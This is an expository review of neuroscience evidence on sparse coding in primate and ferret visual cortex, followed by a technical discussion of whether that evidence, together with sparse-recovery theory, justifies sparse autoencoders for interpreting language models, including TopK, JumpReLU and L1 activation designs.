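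### How rare strong responses are

In a 2000 paper, Vinje and Gallant used electrodes to record 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed the animals films that imitated what a neuron receives as an animal looks around a photograph. Each patch of the photograph stayed still for about a third of a second before the view jumped to another. The smallest films just covered the neuron's receptive field, and the largest were four times as wide. Stimuli outside the receptive field do not make a neuron fire by themselves, but they can strengthen or weaken its response to what is inside.

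Larger films made the responses sparser. The average Vinje–Gallant index, which here measures lifetime sparseness over the frames of a film, rose from 41% for the smallest films to 52%, 61% and 62% as the films got larger. Part of this sparseness came from brief bursts of firing after each jump. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each still period, the index was lower but still rose with size, from 23% for the smallest films to 45% for the largest. In 22 neurons they also tried rapidly changing gratings, artificial patterns of stripes, and found no significant difference in sparseness. Sparse responses in V1 are therefore not evidence of a special match to natural scenes.

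To examine the population, Vinje and Gallant pooled the responses of all neurons to all frames and computed kurtosis, which rose from 4.1 to 10.2 as the films got larger. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pooling discards the information about which neurons responded to which frames. They also compared pairs of neurons that had seen nearly the same film, treating each neuron's responses as a vector. Neurons with proportional responses are 0 degrees apart, and neurons that never fired on the same frames are 90 degrees apart. The average angle increased from 51 to 67 degrees, so larger films made the neurons less redundant.

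According to *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, other researchers found the same increase in sparseness in cats, though it may apply only to excitatory neurons, not inhibitory ones.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, measured population sparseness directly. They gave V1 neurons in two awake macaques a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires, and watched the neurons through a laser microscope. They recorded 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other, in an area less than a millimetre wide in layer 2, near the surface of the cortex. Each animal saw 2,250 patches of natural photographs three times each, for one second at a time.

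Tang and colleagues counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of the neuron's highest response to any image. An average image drew strong responses from 6.0 of the 1,225 neurons (0.49%) in the first animal and 4.1 of the 982 (0.42%) in the second. For lifetime sparseness, they report that an average neuron responded strongly to 11 of the 2,250 images (0.49%) in the first animal and 9.3 (0.41%) in the second.

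These percentages have to agree, because mean L0 divided by the number of units always equals mean firing density. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the two kinds of sparseness go together, although Tang and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. The study's finding that a few neurons dominated the response to every image is better evidence for population sparseness.

A neuron can still be active when its response is below half of the peak. To find out what these weaker responses contribute, Tang and colleagues tried to identify which of the 2,250 images an animal was seeing from its neural responses. They averaged the responses from two of the three presentations of each image and matched the third to the nearest average. Guessing would succeed 0.04% of the time.

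| Responses used | First animal | Second animal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 38% |
| Strongest 0.5% only | 28% | 21% |
| All except the strongest 0.5% | about half of the full accuracy | about half of the full accuracy |
| All except the strongest 5% | close to zero | close to zero |

The strongest 0.5% of responses carry a large share of the information. But Tang and colleagues needed the strongest 40% of responses in one animal and 30% in the other to reach 99% of the full accuracy. The 0.5% figure therefore describes how sharply the responses peak, not how many neurons are needed to represent an image.

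Tang and colleagues' figure also depends on the layer they measured and the method they used. Layer 2 may be sparser than deeper layers, where neurons tend to fire more. The imaging method misses some responses below about 10 spikes per second. The researchers chose the half-peak threshold partly because the usual sparseness indices are sensitive to errors at these low rates.

*Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports that V1 neurons responded more sparsely when animals moved their eyes over an image than when the image flashed up. It gives Tang and colleagues' lifetime values as 0.49 and 0.41 and calls them somewhat lower than its own. But Tang and colleagues' values are percentages of images, where a lower number means a sparser code, so the two sets of numbers do not appear to be comparable.

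### Sparse compared with what?

The paper on spiking neurons points out that there is no obvious absolute standard for calling cortical activity sparse. *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex* (Willmore, Mazer and Gallant, 2011) is a useful reference that tested three common assumptions about sparse codes.

Willmore and colleagues show that a lifetime-sparse code can use any number of spikes, although many researchers had assumed that it needs few. If every neuron fired ten times as fast in response to every image, the lifetime Vinje–Gallant index would stay the same, but the spikes would use ten times as much energy. Lifetime-sparse codes also need not be population-sparse, although researchers had assumed that they were.

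Willmore and colleagues measured responses to natural images in macaque V1, V2 and V4 and found that lifetime sparseness did not increase from one area to the next. We might expect an increase if the brain maximized lifetime sparseness, which was the remaining assumption. Firing rates during a demanding visual task were also higher than theories based on energy costs allow. *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex* (Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson, 2009) reports a smaller excess in anaesthetized ferrets, where the median rate was 4.1 spikes per second.

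Willmore and colleagues found that the responses in all three areas fit well with an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and stronger ones become steadily rarer. For a given average firing rate, this distribution has the highest possible entropy, so the neuron makes the fullest use of its range of responses. They conclude that the data fit the goal of conveying as much information as possible with a limited average firing rate, rather than the goal of maximizing sparseness. Responses that met the first goal would still look moderately sparse.

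Rolls and Treves (1997) found that low firing rates carried much more of a neuron's information than high ones in the inferotemporal cortex. This was partly because low rates were so common, and partly because responses varied more from trial to trial at intermediate and high rates.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that many neurons also signal by firing less. They used silicon probes to record 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 of macaques viewing thousands of natural images. They then trained a "digital twin" of each neuron, a neural network that predicts the neuron's response to any image, and ran the accurate twins (443 for V1 and 205 for V4) on 1.2 million images.

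Lifetime sparseness was measured by skewness, which is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Neurons ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse at all. Those with a skewness below 2, the value for an exponential distribution, counted as non-sparse. They made up 315 of the 443 V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons, and tended to fire steadily even at a blank grey screen. Some images raised their firing above this baseline, and others, which resembled one another, pushed it below. The same pattern appeared in three visual areas of mice.

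Karantzas and colleagues describe the code in visual cortex as "distributed rather than strongly sparse". They mean that neurons give graded responses to many images, which is a claim about lifetime sparseness and does not imply that all neurons are equally active. They suggest that the population could still be sparse if the same image excites some neurons and suppresses others, but they did not measure this.

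Most of their conclusions rest on predicted responses, and they excluded nearly half of the V4 neurons because the predictions were too poor. They checked the predictions against recordings and found that non-sparse neurons fired below baseline for the test image with the lowest predicted response. Skewness computed from predictions also correlated moderately with skewness computed from recordings (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4).

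The exponential distribution allows a rough comparison between results on different scales.

| Measure | Value for exponential responses | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Vinje–Gallant index | 50% | 41% to 62%, depending on film size (Vinje and Gallant) |
| Kurtosis | 6 | 4.1 to 10.2, depending on film size (Vinje and Gallant) |
| Share of 2,250 images above half of the peak | about 1.9% | 0.41% and 0.49% (Tang and colleagues) |
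| Skewness | 2 | below 2 in 71% of V1 neurons and 82% of V4 neurons (Karantzas and colleagues) |

By this standard, the neurons that Vinje and Gallant recorded had close to exponential response distributions. Pooling neurons with different average rates also tends to raise kurtosis, so a kurtosis of 10.2 does not mean that individual neurons were much sparser than exponential.

Tang and colleagues' neurons were about four times as sparse as neurons with exponentially distributed responses would be, which is much less dramatic than 0.5% sounds. The half-peak measure gives small numbers partly because it depends on how many images the researchers show. With more images, the highest response is likely to be higher, so a smaller share of the others reach half of it. For exponentially distributed responses to N images, the expected share is about 0.89/√N, or 9% for 100 images and 1.9% for 2,250.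 Tang and colleagues describe their result as a tenfold increase over the sparseness that earlier studies had inferred, but a study with fewer images would have found less sparseness even in the same neurons.

Tang and colleagues and Karantzas and colleagues both studied V1 in awake macaques with natural images, but their descriptions seem contradictory. Some of the difference may be real, since Tang and colleagues imaged only layer 2, while Karantzas and colleagues used probes that passed through the depth of the cortex. Some may also come from the methods. A neuron that fires steadily and changes its rate a little with every image can still reach half of its peak on very few images if one or two excite it strongly, so the half-peak measure would count it as sparse. Imaging that misses low firing rates would also hide much of the suppression.

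### Does the cortex work to make its code sparser?

Neural activity can be sparse because neurons are selective, even if the brain does nothing to increase sparseness. Berkes, White and Fiser therefore looked for the changes in sparseness that should occur if the brain optimizes it. They first trained a 48-unit version of Olshausen and Field's model on patches of natural images and confirmed that its code became sparser as it learned. If V1 learns in the same way, its code should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience.

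They tested this in 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Sixteen electrodes in V1 recorded activity while the animals watched scenes from a film. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness and −0.75 and −0.79 for two measures of population sparseness. The neurons also became more dependent on one another.

Berkes and colleagues also predicted that, if V1 works like the model, anaesthesia should make its code less sparse. Suppose an input y is a weighted sum of two units' activity, y = x₁ + 1.3x₂, and that y = 2. Infinitely many pairs of values fit, including x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.77, but only two use a single unit: x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, and x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1.54. To settle on one of these, the units must compete, and in the model an active unit suppresses the others through the connections between them. When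 Berkes and colleagues weakened these connections, several units responded to the same input and sparseness fell. Light anaesthesia is thought to disrupt connections within the cortex while leaving the input from the eyes mostly intact.

Instead, all three measures of sparseness rose with the dose in three rats watching a film shot with a head-mounted camera by a person walking through woods. In a separate test with a flickering screen, the signal-to-noise ratio did not fall significantly, so visual information was still reaching the cortex.

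These results count against the idea that V1 maximizes sparseness, but the anaesthesia result has an alternative explanation. Anaesthesia lowers firing rates, and Berkes and colleagues counted spikes in 25-millisecond intervals. They note that multiplying every firing rate by the same factor leaves their index unchanged, but this does not hold when the index is computed from spike counts in short intervals, many of which contain no spikes. If spikes arrive at random with an average of λ per interval, the index is about 1/(1 + λ). Halving λ from 0.5 to 0.25 then raises the index from 0.67 to 0.80, although the neuron is no more selective than before. The same effect could explain part of the decline in ferrets if the neurons of older animals fire faster.

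Each electrode also picked up several neurons at once, which makes the code look less sparse than it is, as Berkes and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that comparisons between conditions are still valid, but this is true only if the number of neurons per electrode stays about the same as an animal grows.

Vinje and Gallant's finding that stimuli around the receptive field make responses sparser is consistent with this. It shows that interactions between neurons can increase sparseness, but not that these interactions are organized for that purpose across the cortex as a whole, and other connections may add activity.

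### How evenly neurons share the activity

None of these studies measured dispersal directly, for example by computing the entropy of usage. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) came closest in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*. They asked whether different images activate different neurons or whether the same neurons always respond most. They correlated the responses of all the neurons for every pair of images, and called the average correlation the pseudosparseness index. It is 0 if each image activates a new random set of neurons, and 1 if the pattern of activity never changes. In their simulated example, two populations have the same kurtosis, 1.705, but one has an index of 0 and the other an index of 1.

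The index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98 across 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex.

| Area | Neurons | Stimuli | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, first animal | 66 | 540 natural images | 0.78 |
| V1, second animal | 44 | 540 natural images | 0.67 |
| V2 | 37 | 8 gratings | 0.70 |
| MT, which responds to motion | 45 | 200 natural film stimuli | 0.62 |
| Anterior inferotemporal cortex | 122 | 110 objects | 0.64 |
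| Perirhinal cortex | 92 | 110 objects | 0.81 |
| Lateral intraparietal cortex | 53 | 8 shapes | 0.98 |
| Frontal eye field | 72 | 8 shapes | 0.97 |

The most active neurons were also the same for different kinds of stimuli. In the first V1 animal, the correlation between neurons' average responses to gratings and to natural images was 0.987.

This is evidence of uneven activity. Suppose each neuron's response is a fixed average plus variation that is unrelated from one image to the next. The index is then the share of the differences between neurons, on a typical image, that comes from their fixed averages. A score of 0.78 means that about 78% of those differences would be there whatever the animal saw.

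The index compares the fixed differences between neurons with the changes between images and ignores the total amount of activity, so it still does not measure dispersal. If three neurons always fired at about 100, 101 and 102 spikes per second, and their rates changed by even less between images, the index would be close to 1 even though their shares of the activity were almost equal.

Lehky and colleagues conclude that high pseudosparseness reduces the information a population carries, but whether it does depends on noise. Suppose three neurons fire at 11, 20 and 30 spikes per second to one image and at 10, 21 and 30 to another. The correlation between the two response patterns is 0.996, but a decoder given each neuron's usual rate could tell the images apart if the responses were reliable. In their simulation, most of the pseudosparseness came from differences in baseline firing, and removing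 those differences lowered the index from 0.74 to 0.33.

Their simulation also shows that the index rises when the images cover only some of the features the neurons respond to, because the remaining neurons seem idle. With only eight shapes, we can't tell a neuron that is rarely used from one whose preferred shape was missing, so the scores near 1 in the table deserve the least weight. The V1 and V2 recordings also came from anaesthetized animals.

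The other studies provide even less evidence about dispersal. Tang and colleagues report that most of their neurons responded strongly to at least one image, which suggests that few were idle. But they located neurons by looking for responses, so their sample excluded silent neurons. Measuring each response against the neuron's own peak also hides differences in overall activity, because a neuron that peaks at 5 spikes per second counts as much as one that peaks at 100. Lehky and colleagues warn that dividing by each neuron's mean has a similar effect and brings their index artificially close to zero. Vinje and Gallant's angles measure how similar two neurons' responses are, but not how active either neuron is.

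Small samples make these problems worse. If each neuron independently has a 0.5% chance of responding strongly to an image, a sample of 66 neurons will contain no strong response to about 72% of images. With ten neurons, kurtosis cannot exceed about 5, however sparse the code. For natural images, Lehky and colleagues found an average kurtosis of 3.04 with 66 V1 neurons, but −0.59 with samples of ten. Their pseudosparseness index depended much less on sample size.

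Dispersal is also hard to measure, because a few very active or nearly silent neurons can change the result, and recordings are unlikely to sample both fairly. Experimenters using electrodes find neurons by their spikes, so they tend to miss those that seldom fire, and they can mistake several neurons picked up by one electrode for a single very active neuron. A good measurement would need a large and complete sample of neurons, firing rates on a common scale, and images that cover what the animal normally sees.

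### What is established

Strong responses are rare in the V1 of awake monkeys, both for individual neurons and, at least in layer 2, for the population. How rare they are depends on the threshold, the size of the stimulus and the number of images. There is also good evidence that weaker responses carry information and that neurons in the same area differ widely in selectivity.

The evidence that the visual cortex maximizes sparseness is much weaker. Olshausen and Field's model makes this idea plausible, but sparseness does not increase from V1 to V4, and in ferrets it appears to fall with visual experience. A limit on average firing rates would explain moderate sparseness just as well.

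It is unclear whether the cortex disperses its activity. In the recordings that Lehky and colleagues analysed, some neurons were consistently more active than others, so the perfectly equal use of neurons in Field's definition is unlikely. The recordings do not show what share of the activity came from those neurons, or how many neurons are almost never active.

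## Whether evidence about brains supports sparse dictionaries

Accounts of SAEs often start with neuroscience. Barez and colleagues trace the method to neuroscientists who "posited that brains represent information using sparse, interpretable basis signals". Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, write that Olshausen and Field's sparse coding "inspired SAEs as a framework for interpreting artificial neural networks". Both claims concern the idea's origin, while Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, presents sparsity more broadly as "a unifying principle for intelligent systems", whether made of neurons or silicon chips.

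For this history to count as evidence, we need an argument with four steps:

1. Brains use sparse codes.
2. They do so because the causes of sensory data are sparse, meaning that any one scene contains few of the things that could be in it.
3. Artificial networks learn to represent the same kind of causes.
4. A sparse decomposition of their activation vectors therefore recovers meaningful features.

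In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) develop the step of the argument from sparse causes to recovered features. They expect the causes to be sparse because "each image contains only a small subset of all possible objects".

### Whether brains use sparse codes

The recordings support only a moderate version of this claim. Strong responses are rare in V1, but many neurons give graded responses to many images, and in ferrets the code seems to become less sparse with visual experience. Klindt and colleagues note that codes spread over whole populations are common in motor control but less so in visual areas.

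*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) equates sparse coding with the "grandmother cell" theory, in which a neuron fires only for one complex thing, such as a particular person. This is too strict, because Field's sparse distributed code does not need such neurons. Evidence against grandmother cells is therefore not evidence against sparse coding. Evidence that neurons respond rarely also does not show that each one has a single meaning.

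*Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes biological neurons as polysemantic, in that many seem to represent several things. Its example is dopamine neurons, which signal both how valuable a stimulus is and how much it stands out. Ba's group separated the two signals with its own kind of sparse autoencoder, which describes a neuron's activity as a sum of short response shapes, each occurring at only a few moments. Neuroscientists thus have the same problem as interpretability researchers and have tried a similar solution. But Ba asks of the components found in both fields, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?" Until that question is answered, using sparse autoencoders on brain recordings does not justify using them on language models.

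A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that moderate sparseness is enough, since an SAE does not need to imitate V1 exactly. But the brain evidence would then offer little guidance on how sparse a dictionary should be, because an L0 of 20 and an L0 of 200 are both sparse in a dictionary of 32,768 latents.

### Whose code is sparse

Any sparseness in the brain is in the neurons' own activity, which other neurons receive. With an SAE, the researcher imposes sparseness on a description of a language model's activation vector. The vector itself is dense, with almost no zero entries, and the model never uses the SAE's code.

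If the comparison with brains held literally, the network's own neurons would be sparse and easy to interpret, and an SAE would be unnecessary. The comparison also suggests building sparseness into the network, which Bricken and colleagues tried without success.

This objection has a good reply. Olshausen and Field applied their model to photographs, not to V1 activity, and it produced a sparse code even though nearly every pixel in a photograph has some brightness. If we treat the activation vector as the photograph and the SAE as V1, it makes sense that the input is dense and the code is sparse.

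But the reply also limits what we can infer from V1. V1 may show that an animal benefits from recoding dense images sparsely, but it doesn't show that a language model's activation vectors are sums of a few underlying causes, as photographs roughly are. We have to study the model to find that out.

### Which reasons for sparseness transfer

Brains could have sparse codes for reasons unrelated to the causes of sensory data. The most familiar reason is that spikes use energy. Language models have no comparable constraint keeping activations at zero, because standard training does not penalize activity and an ordinary matrix multiplication takes about the same amount of computation whether its inputs are zero or not.

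Sparse activity also helps a network store memories in the connections between its units, because patterns that share many active units interfere with each other. In a network of 1,000 units, two random patterns with 500 active units each share 250 on average, while two with 20 active units each share only 0.4. Bricken found a link between attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens, and Sparse Distributed Memory, a classic theory of human memory. He also used that theory to help a network learn new things without forgetting old ones. These benefits depend on sparse activity inside the network while it learns, but researchers train an SAE after the model has finished learning, so the SAE's code cannot provide them.

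Bricken also found that adding noise during training pushes networks towards sparse representations, and suggested that this may help explain sparseness in the brain. If it does, sparse brain activity is weaker evidence that the causes of sensory data are sparse, because noisy neurons could produce sparse codes even if those causes were not sparse.

Two other reasons for sparsity in brains apply better to artificial networks. One is that the data have sparse causes, which could matter to any system that learns from the data. A photograph shows few of all possible objects, and a paragraph concerns few of all possible topics. But some causes are always present, such as the lighting in a photograph or a word's position in its sentence.

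The remaining reason is easy read-out. A later layer can read a feature by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction. Zhao writes out the result for feature i, where xᵢ is its strength and wᵢ its direction, with length one:

reading of feature i = xᵢ + (sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ over all j ≠ i)

Interference from other features is a sum that has few terms when few features are present. A network therefore benefits when its features are sparse, even if its activation vectors are dense. This is a good reason to expect sparse features in a language model, and it doesn't depend on anything about brains.

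### Whether networks learn the causes of their data

In Klindt and colleagues' framework, an unknown process turns a sparse set of causes, such as "elephant" and "pink ball", into an image, and a network turns the image into an activation vector. Both processes are complicated, but the framework requires their combination to be linear. The activation vector for an elephant with a pink ball should therefore be the sum of the vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball.

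One test of whether vectors for separate objects add up used images generated with GPT-4 and photographs of a dog and a cat, alone and together. In the vision model ViT-B/16, the vectors for the two separate images summed to approximately the vector for the combined image. Over ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while the same test on raw pixels showed no significant improvement (p ≈ 0.88). The result is encouraging, but ten examples with two conspicuous objects each are a small sample of what a model can represent.

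The framework also relies on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks that learn to classify. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, the activation vector is a linear function of the causes if the network and its linear classifier reach the lowest possible loss. But the theorem requires as many dimensions as causes, so it doesn't cover superposition, where a large dictionary is most useful. It also assumes that the causes are dense. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

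Addition alone cannot represent which features belong to the same object. The vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the scene contains a blue triangle and a red square or a red triangle and a blue square. A network that can distinguish these scenes must represent something besides the four features, and a dictionary containing only those four would miss it.

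Sparsity can make a representation much easier for people to understand without making it a better description of the brain. Klindt and colleagues report that Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared a sparse, non-negative representation of words with one from a standard statistical decomposition. On a test of whether people could make sense of the dimensions, precision was 92% for the sparse representation and 46% for the other, but the two predicted brain scans and human behaviour about equally well.

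### An argument that needs no brain

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the superposition hypothesis the "core motivation" for SAEs and states it without mentioning brains. The hypothesis holds that activation vectors are sums of a few feature directions, so we need to know whether we can recover the features from their sum. Signal-processing researchers study this problem as sparse recovery and compressed sensing.

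The answer depends on how similar the directions are. The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute value of dᵢ · dⱼ for any two different directions, each of length one. It is 0 if all directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them lie along the same line. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) restates a theorem by Donoho and colleagues. If

K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no activation vector has two different exact codes with at most K non-zero entries each. A short proof goes as follows:

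1. Suppose that there are two such codes, z and z′, so that Dz = Dz′. Their difference, s = z − z′, has at most 2K non-zero entries, and Ds = 0.
2. Let sᵢ be the entry of s with the largest absolute value. Since Ds = 0, the term sᵢdᵢ must cancel the sum of all the other terms sⱼdⱼ.
3. Project everything onto dᵢ. The term sᵢdᵢ gives sᵢ. Each of the other terms, of which at most 2K − 1 are non-zero, gives at most μ|sᵢ| in absolute value. They can cancel sᵢ only if (2K − 1)μ ≥ 1.
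4. This means that K ≥ ½(1 + 1/μ). If K is smaller than that, a second code cannot exist.

Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when there are more directions than dimensions. For m directions in n dimensions, the Welch bound gives the lowest possible value:

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

With 32,768 latents and 2,304 dimensions, this is √(30,464 / (2,304 × 32,767)), or about 0.020. The theorem then requires K to be less than 25.4, so the guarantee covers at most 25 active latents, and far fewer for less ideal dictionaries.

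| Dictionary of 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions | Coherence | Active latents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible coherence | 0.020 | 25 |
| Random directions | about 0.13 | 4 |
| Any dictionary with two directions 60 degrees apart | at least 0.5 | 1 |

A single pair of similar directions reduces the guarantee to one active latent, even if all other pairs are almost perpendicular. Features with related meanings may well have similar directions, so the theorem probably gives no useful guarantee for a real SAE. *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) similarly notes that the guarantees for methods that find a code by minimizing L1 do not apply when the directions are too correlated.

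### Why the bound may be too strict

Recovery can succeed even when the condition is not met, because the theorem has to cover the worst possible set of active latents, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. Suppose the coherence is 0.02 and 64 latents are active at strength 1. In the worst case, the other 63 change the reading of one latent by 63 × 0.02, or about 1.3, which is more than the latent's own strength. If the overlaps are positive and negative at random, a typical change is √63 × 0.02, or about 0.16.

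Other properties of a dictionary can also give better guarantees than coherence does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes restricted isometry, which roughly means that any small group of directions behaves almost as if they were perpendicular. With this property, researchers can recover every code with k non-zero entries if

n ≥ C · k · log(m/k)

where C is a constant that the theory does not fix at a single value. For 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 latents, using natural logarithms, k can be about 570 if C is 1 and about 76 if C is 5. Both are well above 25. Suitable random dictionaries have the property, but nobody can assume that a trained one does, and it is much harder to check than coherence.

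Spreading feature directions widely does not guarantee that different combinations of features produce different activation vectors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are as far apart as possible, but they add up to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength has the same activation vector as an input with none.

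Average-case results don't require recovery to work for every set of features. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study features that are either present or absent, with the present ones chosen at random. They read out the features in a single step, by projecting onto each direction, adding an offset and applying ReLU, much as an SAE's encoder does. If coherence is low and the directions cover the space almost evenly, this step identifies the right features with high probability when up to on the order of n/log m are present. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is about 220 features for the dictionary above.

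*Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) cites results in which requiring activations to be non-negative is also enough to make the solution unique, provided the directions overlap little. An SAE with ReLU activations already meets this requirement.

The average-case result is the most relevant of these to SAEs, but its assumptions are also open to doubt because features in text do not occur at random. A passage about Paris is likely to involve France, museums and French names. Related features are also the most likely to have similar directions, so interference could be closer to the worst case than to the average.

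Even when a unique sparse code exists, an SAE may not find it. According to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), a single encoding step can find the code if the directions overlap little enough. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof by O'Neill and colleagues (2025) that an SAE's encoder is too simple to recover everything that sparse recovery theory allows. More complex encoders recovered codes better and produced more interpretable latents. Klindt and colleagues suggest that weak encoders may explain why SAEs trained on the same model often find different latents. Another possible explanation is that the activation vectors do not have a unique sparse code.

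Recovery theory makes a clearer case for sparse dictionaries than evidence about brains does, because it specifies the conditions that must hold. But it assumes that each activation vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions, and it cannot show that this is true.

### Features that depend on context

Lubana and colleagues challenge one part of this assumption, that features at one token are independent of those at other tokens. They interpret the SAE's training objective probabilistically. The reconstruction error measures how well a code explains the data, and the sparsity penalty reflects how likely each code is before the data are seen. The objective adds the penalties across tokens, which corresponds to multiplying the probabilities of their codes. It therefore treats each token's code as an independent draw from one distribution, with the same expected number of active latents at the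 start of a text as at the end.

They then examined the activation vectors of two language models and found a different pattern. The number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors at a given position rose steadily through the text. The vectors for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's vector.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part it predicts from earlier tokens and a remainder, and requires only the remainder to be sparse. They trained it and several SAEs on a billion activation vectors from the model Gemma-2-2B. The new method and the best SAE reconstructed activations about equally well, with errors of 0.139 each on web text and 0.152 and 0.149, respectively, on code.

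But the codes contained different information. Lubana and colleagues split the activation vectors into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each code was to these components.

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of SAE | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal method, predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal method, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

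The predicted part grouped a story's tokens by event, while SAE codes mostly grouped them by word. In another test, the model read 500 tokens from a random walk between nine words linked in a hidden network, and learned which words could follow which. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the last word's code with another word's code. When they used the predicted part as the code, the model's predictions changed to match the network for four of the nine words, compared with none for any other code.

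There are two reasons to be cautious. The new method's advantage in tracking context is partly built in, because it can use earlier tokens when it computes a code and an SAE cannot. Also, the same SAE latent can stay active throughout a passage even though the objective does not reward links between tokens. The assumption is more restrictive when a design fixes the number of active latents, because later tokens cannot use more latents even if they contain more information.

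The method also worked less well in a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, where the predicted part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues accept that ordinary SAEs may suit later layers, and they add that the new part may not be independent over time.

Their reading of neuroscience weakens the original argument from brains. They report that recordings from whole populations of neurons often showed activity organized along low-dimensional curved surfaces called manifolds. Some neuroscientists therefore urged their field to drop the assumption that the brain computes with independently firing units that each have one meaning. Anyone who justifies SAEs by the success of sparse coding in neuroscience should also consider this later work. Lubana and colleagues also borrow from neuroscience when they separate predictable signals from new ones, but they checked that language models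 have this structure before building a method around it.

### Features with more than one dimension

A sparse dictionary can lose the structure of a feature that is not a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which needs two dimensions. A dictionary could give each day its own latent, with one active at a time. This code would be very sparse and easy to label, but it would lose the order of the days, because Monday's code would be no more similar to Tuesday's than to Thursday's. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that a code with too few active latents has to switch between different sets of latents even for neighbouring points.

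The dictionary still preserves the order of the days, because the directions for neighbouring days are close together. If the seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a coherence of 0.62, so the uniqueness theorem covers only codes with one active latent. Block-sparse codes, which activate latents in groups, are one attempt to represent such features better.

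Hindupur and colleagues show that each type of SAE relies on an assumption about how the data is arranged. In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The same holds for a JumpReLU SAE, which zeroes activations below a learned threshold. A single latent in either SAE can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so its latents compete and the regions where they are active are more flexible. But it works best if concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

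Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data in which each cluster of points represented a concept. In two dimensions, a flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those closer in. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent fires on all of a concept's points and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on a nonseparable one. TopK SAEs scored rather poorly on both.

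Another test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. The TopK SAE explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this happened at k = 8. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to each cluster and explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

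Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for data with both difficulties, called SpaDE. Its latents respond to how close an activation vector is to learned reference points, and their activations always sum to 1. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, a vision model, using images from ten classes. SpaDE had the most selective latents for every class, and perfectly selective ones for four of the classes.

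These results show that the choice of SAE affects which concepts researchers find, but they do not show that SpaDE would work better on a language model. Hindupur and colleagues studied mutually exclusive concepts; for example, an image of a church is not also an image of a fish. In superposition, several features are present at once and add up in the same activation vector. A method that identifies which cluster a point belongs to may not be able to separate such a sum into its features.

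## How the number of active latents per input is limited

For each input, an SAE's encoder computes a number called a pre-activation for every latent by multiplying the activation vector by the encoder's weights and adding an offset. Many pre-activations are positive, so the SAE needs a way to set most of them to zero. The classic SAE relies on the L1 penalty. Newer designs keep only the k largest pre-activations (TopK), keep the largest ones across a whole batch of inputs (BatchTopK), or give each latent its own cut-off (JumpReLU).

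### The L1 penalty

Take a single latent whose direction has length one, and an activation vector that lies along this direction with strength x. If the latent's activation is a, the squared reconstruction error is (x − a)² and the L1 penalty is λa. Training therefore favours the value of a that minimizes

(x − a)² + λa

The slope of this expression is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero when

a = x − λ/2

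Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, the best activation for a latent with true strength x is zero if x is below λ/2 and x − λ/2 otherwise. Researchers call this reduction shrinkage. With λ = 0.4, every active latent loses 0.2, so a strength of 5 loses 4% of its value and a strength of 0.3 loses two thirds. The penalty cannot remove noise of up to 0.2 without also subtracting 0.2 from every stronger activation.

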